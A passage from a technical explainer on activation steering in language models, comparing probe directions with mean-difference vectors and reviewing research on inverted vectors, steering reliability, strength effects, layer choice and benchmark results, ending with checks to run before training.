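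Detection depends only on the score $w\cdot h$, but the effect of adding $\alpha v$ to *h* depends on the later layers. As a rough approximation, suppose the model's tendency to answer "complaint" depends on *h* through $r\cdot h$. Steering then changes that tendency by $\alpha\, r\cdot v$. Fitting a probe to labelled activations doesn't reveal *r*.

In the earlier example with two coordinates, the mean difference was (2, 1) and the best probe was (0.5, 4). If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, *r* is (1, 0). A step of length one along the mean difference then raises the tendency by 0.89. A step of the same length along the probe raises it by only 0.12, because the probe points mostly along the second coordinate, which does not affect the later layers.

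Steering along the probe can also have the opposite of the intended effect. If *r* is (1, −1), the average complaint still scores 1 higher than the average ordinary email, but a step of length one along the probe lowers the score by 0.87. Adding the full mean difference raises the score by 1, which matches the gap between the class averages. This match always holds when the later layers are linear, which makes the mean difference the safer choice, but real layers are not linear.

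Sadeghi and Becker compared how well good probes and the mean difference steer a model. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

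*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where adding the mean difference itself had the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But when they added the mean activation for invented things minus the mean for real ones, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Without steering, it made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things and presumably refused most of the rest, so steering would have increased refusals if the later layers were linear. The paper attributes the failure to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is unknown.

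A direction made by subtracting the output weights of confident opening words from those of cautious ones worked better, cutting made-up answers to about 40%. Output weights worked even better for a simple formatting habit, wrapping JSON in code fences. The difference between the output weights of the two possible opening tokens detected the habit, and adding that difference in layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the habit every time.

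Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one does not predict whether steering will work. The angle was close to 90 degrees both for behaviours they could steer and for those they couldn't. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similar angles for human values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosines between probes and directions that steered successfully were 0.01 to 0.09, no higher than for random directions.

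### Vectors that work backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, searched systematically for vectors that detect a concept but steer the model away from it. They computed mean differences at individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to be corrected. They kept the heads where the vector detected the concept well, added each vector at many strengths, and scored the model's multiple-choice answers. One vector in Qwen ranked a wealth-seeking example above one that wasn't 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

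The researchers found at least three inverted vectors in each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. This doesn't show how common inversion is, because they picked the three clearest inverted vectors and the three clearest ordinary ones in each case.

In later heads that also detect the concept, an ordinary vector usually pushes activations towards the concept, and an inverted one pushes them away. Classifying vectors as ordinary or inverted by their average push was correct for 81% of the 90 selected vectors and didn't require generating any text.

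Torop and colleagues also used this test to improve a standard steering method, which adds mean differences at the heads that detect a concept best. Reversing the vectors that the test marked as inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. For Gemma, the unsteered truthfulness score was 0.71 out of 1. Using the standard method to raise the score left it at 0.71, and using it to lower the score raised it to 0.75. With the reversals, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65. Inverted vectors are therefore common enough to undermine a widely used method, at least when it steers single heads. Torop and colleagues did not test vectors for a whole layer, which combine many heads.

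### What predicts a reliable vector

A vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. About a third of all answers moved away from the intended behaviour, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

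Two measurements on the training activations predicted which sets would go well. The first is how far the training pairs agree. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the activations for the two answers to question *i*, and *v* is the average of these differences, then agreement is the average cosine between $\Delta_i$ and *v*. The second is how well the two classes separate along *v*:

$$d' = \frac{|m_1 - m_0|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_1^2+s_0^2)}},$$

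where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the class averages along *v* and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances. Higher values of both went with larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and the correlations were statistically significant.

The difference vectors agreed much more in some sets than in others. In the most steerable sets, individual vectors were about twice as long as their average. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out when averaged. If the vectors in a set all have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the set's average vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25. In the six least steerable sets, around half the answers moved the wrong way.

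Changing the training prompts did not make the vectors reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of prompts, some with instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. A vector can also be stable without being reliable. Most vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the vector computed from 500 pairs.

Braun's result is compatible with the perfect detectors that failed to steer, because separation along the steering vector is a different measurement from the accuracy of a separately fitted probe. In Braun's least steerable sets, the classes overlapped along *v* but hardly at all along a fitted probe. Part of this difference is expected, since a probe easily fits its own training examples. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector will steer. Separation along the vector is better evidence, but it can't rule out inversion,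 and Braun tested only one fairly old model.

### How strength changes the effect

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of steering strength for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. There, adding $\alpha$ times the mean difference makes the probability of each next word *z* proportional to

$$p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)},$$

where *p*(*z*) is its original probability and *M*(*z*) is the average log-probability of the word after texts with the concept minus the average after texts without it. Suppose a vector for anger has *M* = 0 for "fine", 1 for "annoyed" and 2 for "furious":

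| Strength | "fine" | "annoyed" | "furious" | Both angry words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 99.6% |

The total for the concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Most individual words, like "annoyed", become more likely at first and then less likely, until the model outputs little besides "furious".

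Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase in its loss is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for very large strengths, the output of a real transformer stops depending on the prompt, because the model normalizes its activations and a long enough vector makes the prompt's contribution negligible. Experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the predicted patterns, although some models shifted toward punctuation instead of words related to the concept.

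A student trained under such a vector would receive almost no information about the email it must classify, unless training first changed its weights to cancel the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which output clearly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that has the largest effect while keeping the loss within a set limit.

### Which layer and which heads

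Every attention head has a mean difference, even if it carries no information about the concept, because the averages of two finite samples are never exactly equal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, fitted a truthfulness probe to each head of Llama 2 7B and found that most scored near chance on held-out examples. The better heads were mostly in the middle layers. The steering method they started from gives every vector the same length, then scales it by the head's usual variation. A head with no signal would therefore be pushed as hard as an informative one, in an essentially random direction. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues steer only the small share of heads with the highest held-out probe accuracy. Given the results on inverted vectors, someone who selects heads this way should also check the sign of each head's vector.

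Detection is less helpful for choosing between layers that all detect well. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), steering the Qwen model succeeded 75% of the time at layer 16 and 58% at layer 12, although detection was equally good at both. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) steers Qwen2.5-32B halfway through its layers because earlier work usually got the best results at about that depth.

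### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails on any of them gets zero. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

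| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had more than twice the steering score. Both scored far below prompting on steering. The mean difference did better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model.

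Steering performs better in newer results. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift of the activations scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B, close to LoRA's 0.914. Both scores are well above LoRA's 2025 score of about 0.64 on that model, probably in part because this experiment tried several learning rates for each concept and kept the best. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines when the steering strength is chosen for each feature.

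Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found one reason why constant vectors fall short. A steering prompt changed a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas a constant vector pushes equally at every word. When they trained a vector whose strength varied from word to word, it compared well with prompting on AxBench.

A vector can steer nearly as well as fine-tuning if it is trained to steer. Most proposals for weak-label training instead use vectors from probes or class averages, which steered much worse on AxBench. But AxBench measures whether a model brings a topic into its writing, and no one has shown that its scores predict how useful a vector is while a model learns to classify.

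### What each use needs

A starting head only needs to detect the concept. Its output is $w\cdot h$ by definition, so no later layers can cancel or reverse it. A direction that fails to steer the model, or steers it the opposite way, can still be an excellent starting point for the head, and so can one that helps select which weak labels to trust.

A vector added during training must control the trait, not just detect it. In the earlier arithmetic for preventative steering, the vector supplied 1.5 of a total shift of 2 toward the unwanted trait, so the weights learned only 0.5. If the vector has only a seventh of the expected effect, like the probe in the two-coordinate example, the weights learn about 1.8. If its effect is reversed, they learn 3.5, so the finished model has more of the trait than ordinary training would have given it.

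Projecting out a direction should leave little of the concept behind, and a direction that detects the concept well can be a bad choice for this too. In the example, removing the probe direction (0.5, 4) leaves 83% of the distance between the class averages, while removing the mean difference (2, 1) makes the averages identical.

### Checks before training

Most of these failures take little effort to detect before a training run. The company in the email example could set aside a few hundred emails with trusted labels, ask the untrained student whether each is a complaint, and record its log-odds of "Yes" over "No" with and without the vector. A vector meant to help the student tell complaints from other emails should widen the gap in log-odds between the two groups, not just raise the log-odds for every email.

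Repeating the test with several random vectors of equal length shows how much of the effect any vector of that length would produce. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions where their usual answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was right. This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text.

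Both adding and subtracting the vector are worth trying. If subtracting it promotes the concept, the vector is inverted and the company can reverse it. Sometimes only adding or only subtracting the vector works. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, adding an empathy vector made a model called Dolphin more empathetic in 94% of tests, but subtracting it made the model's output break down.

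Each test should cover several layers and strengths and also measure the loss on unrelated text. When there are many candidate heads, the method of Torop and colleagues is a fast way to screen them first, because measuring the response of later heads took 2 to 4 seconds per strength, while generating answers took 1.5 to 3 minutes.

These checks describe the model before training. Fine-tuning changes the later layers, so the effect of a fixed vector that passes at the start could weaken or even reverse during the run. Repeating the checks on a few saved checkpoints would reveal this.
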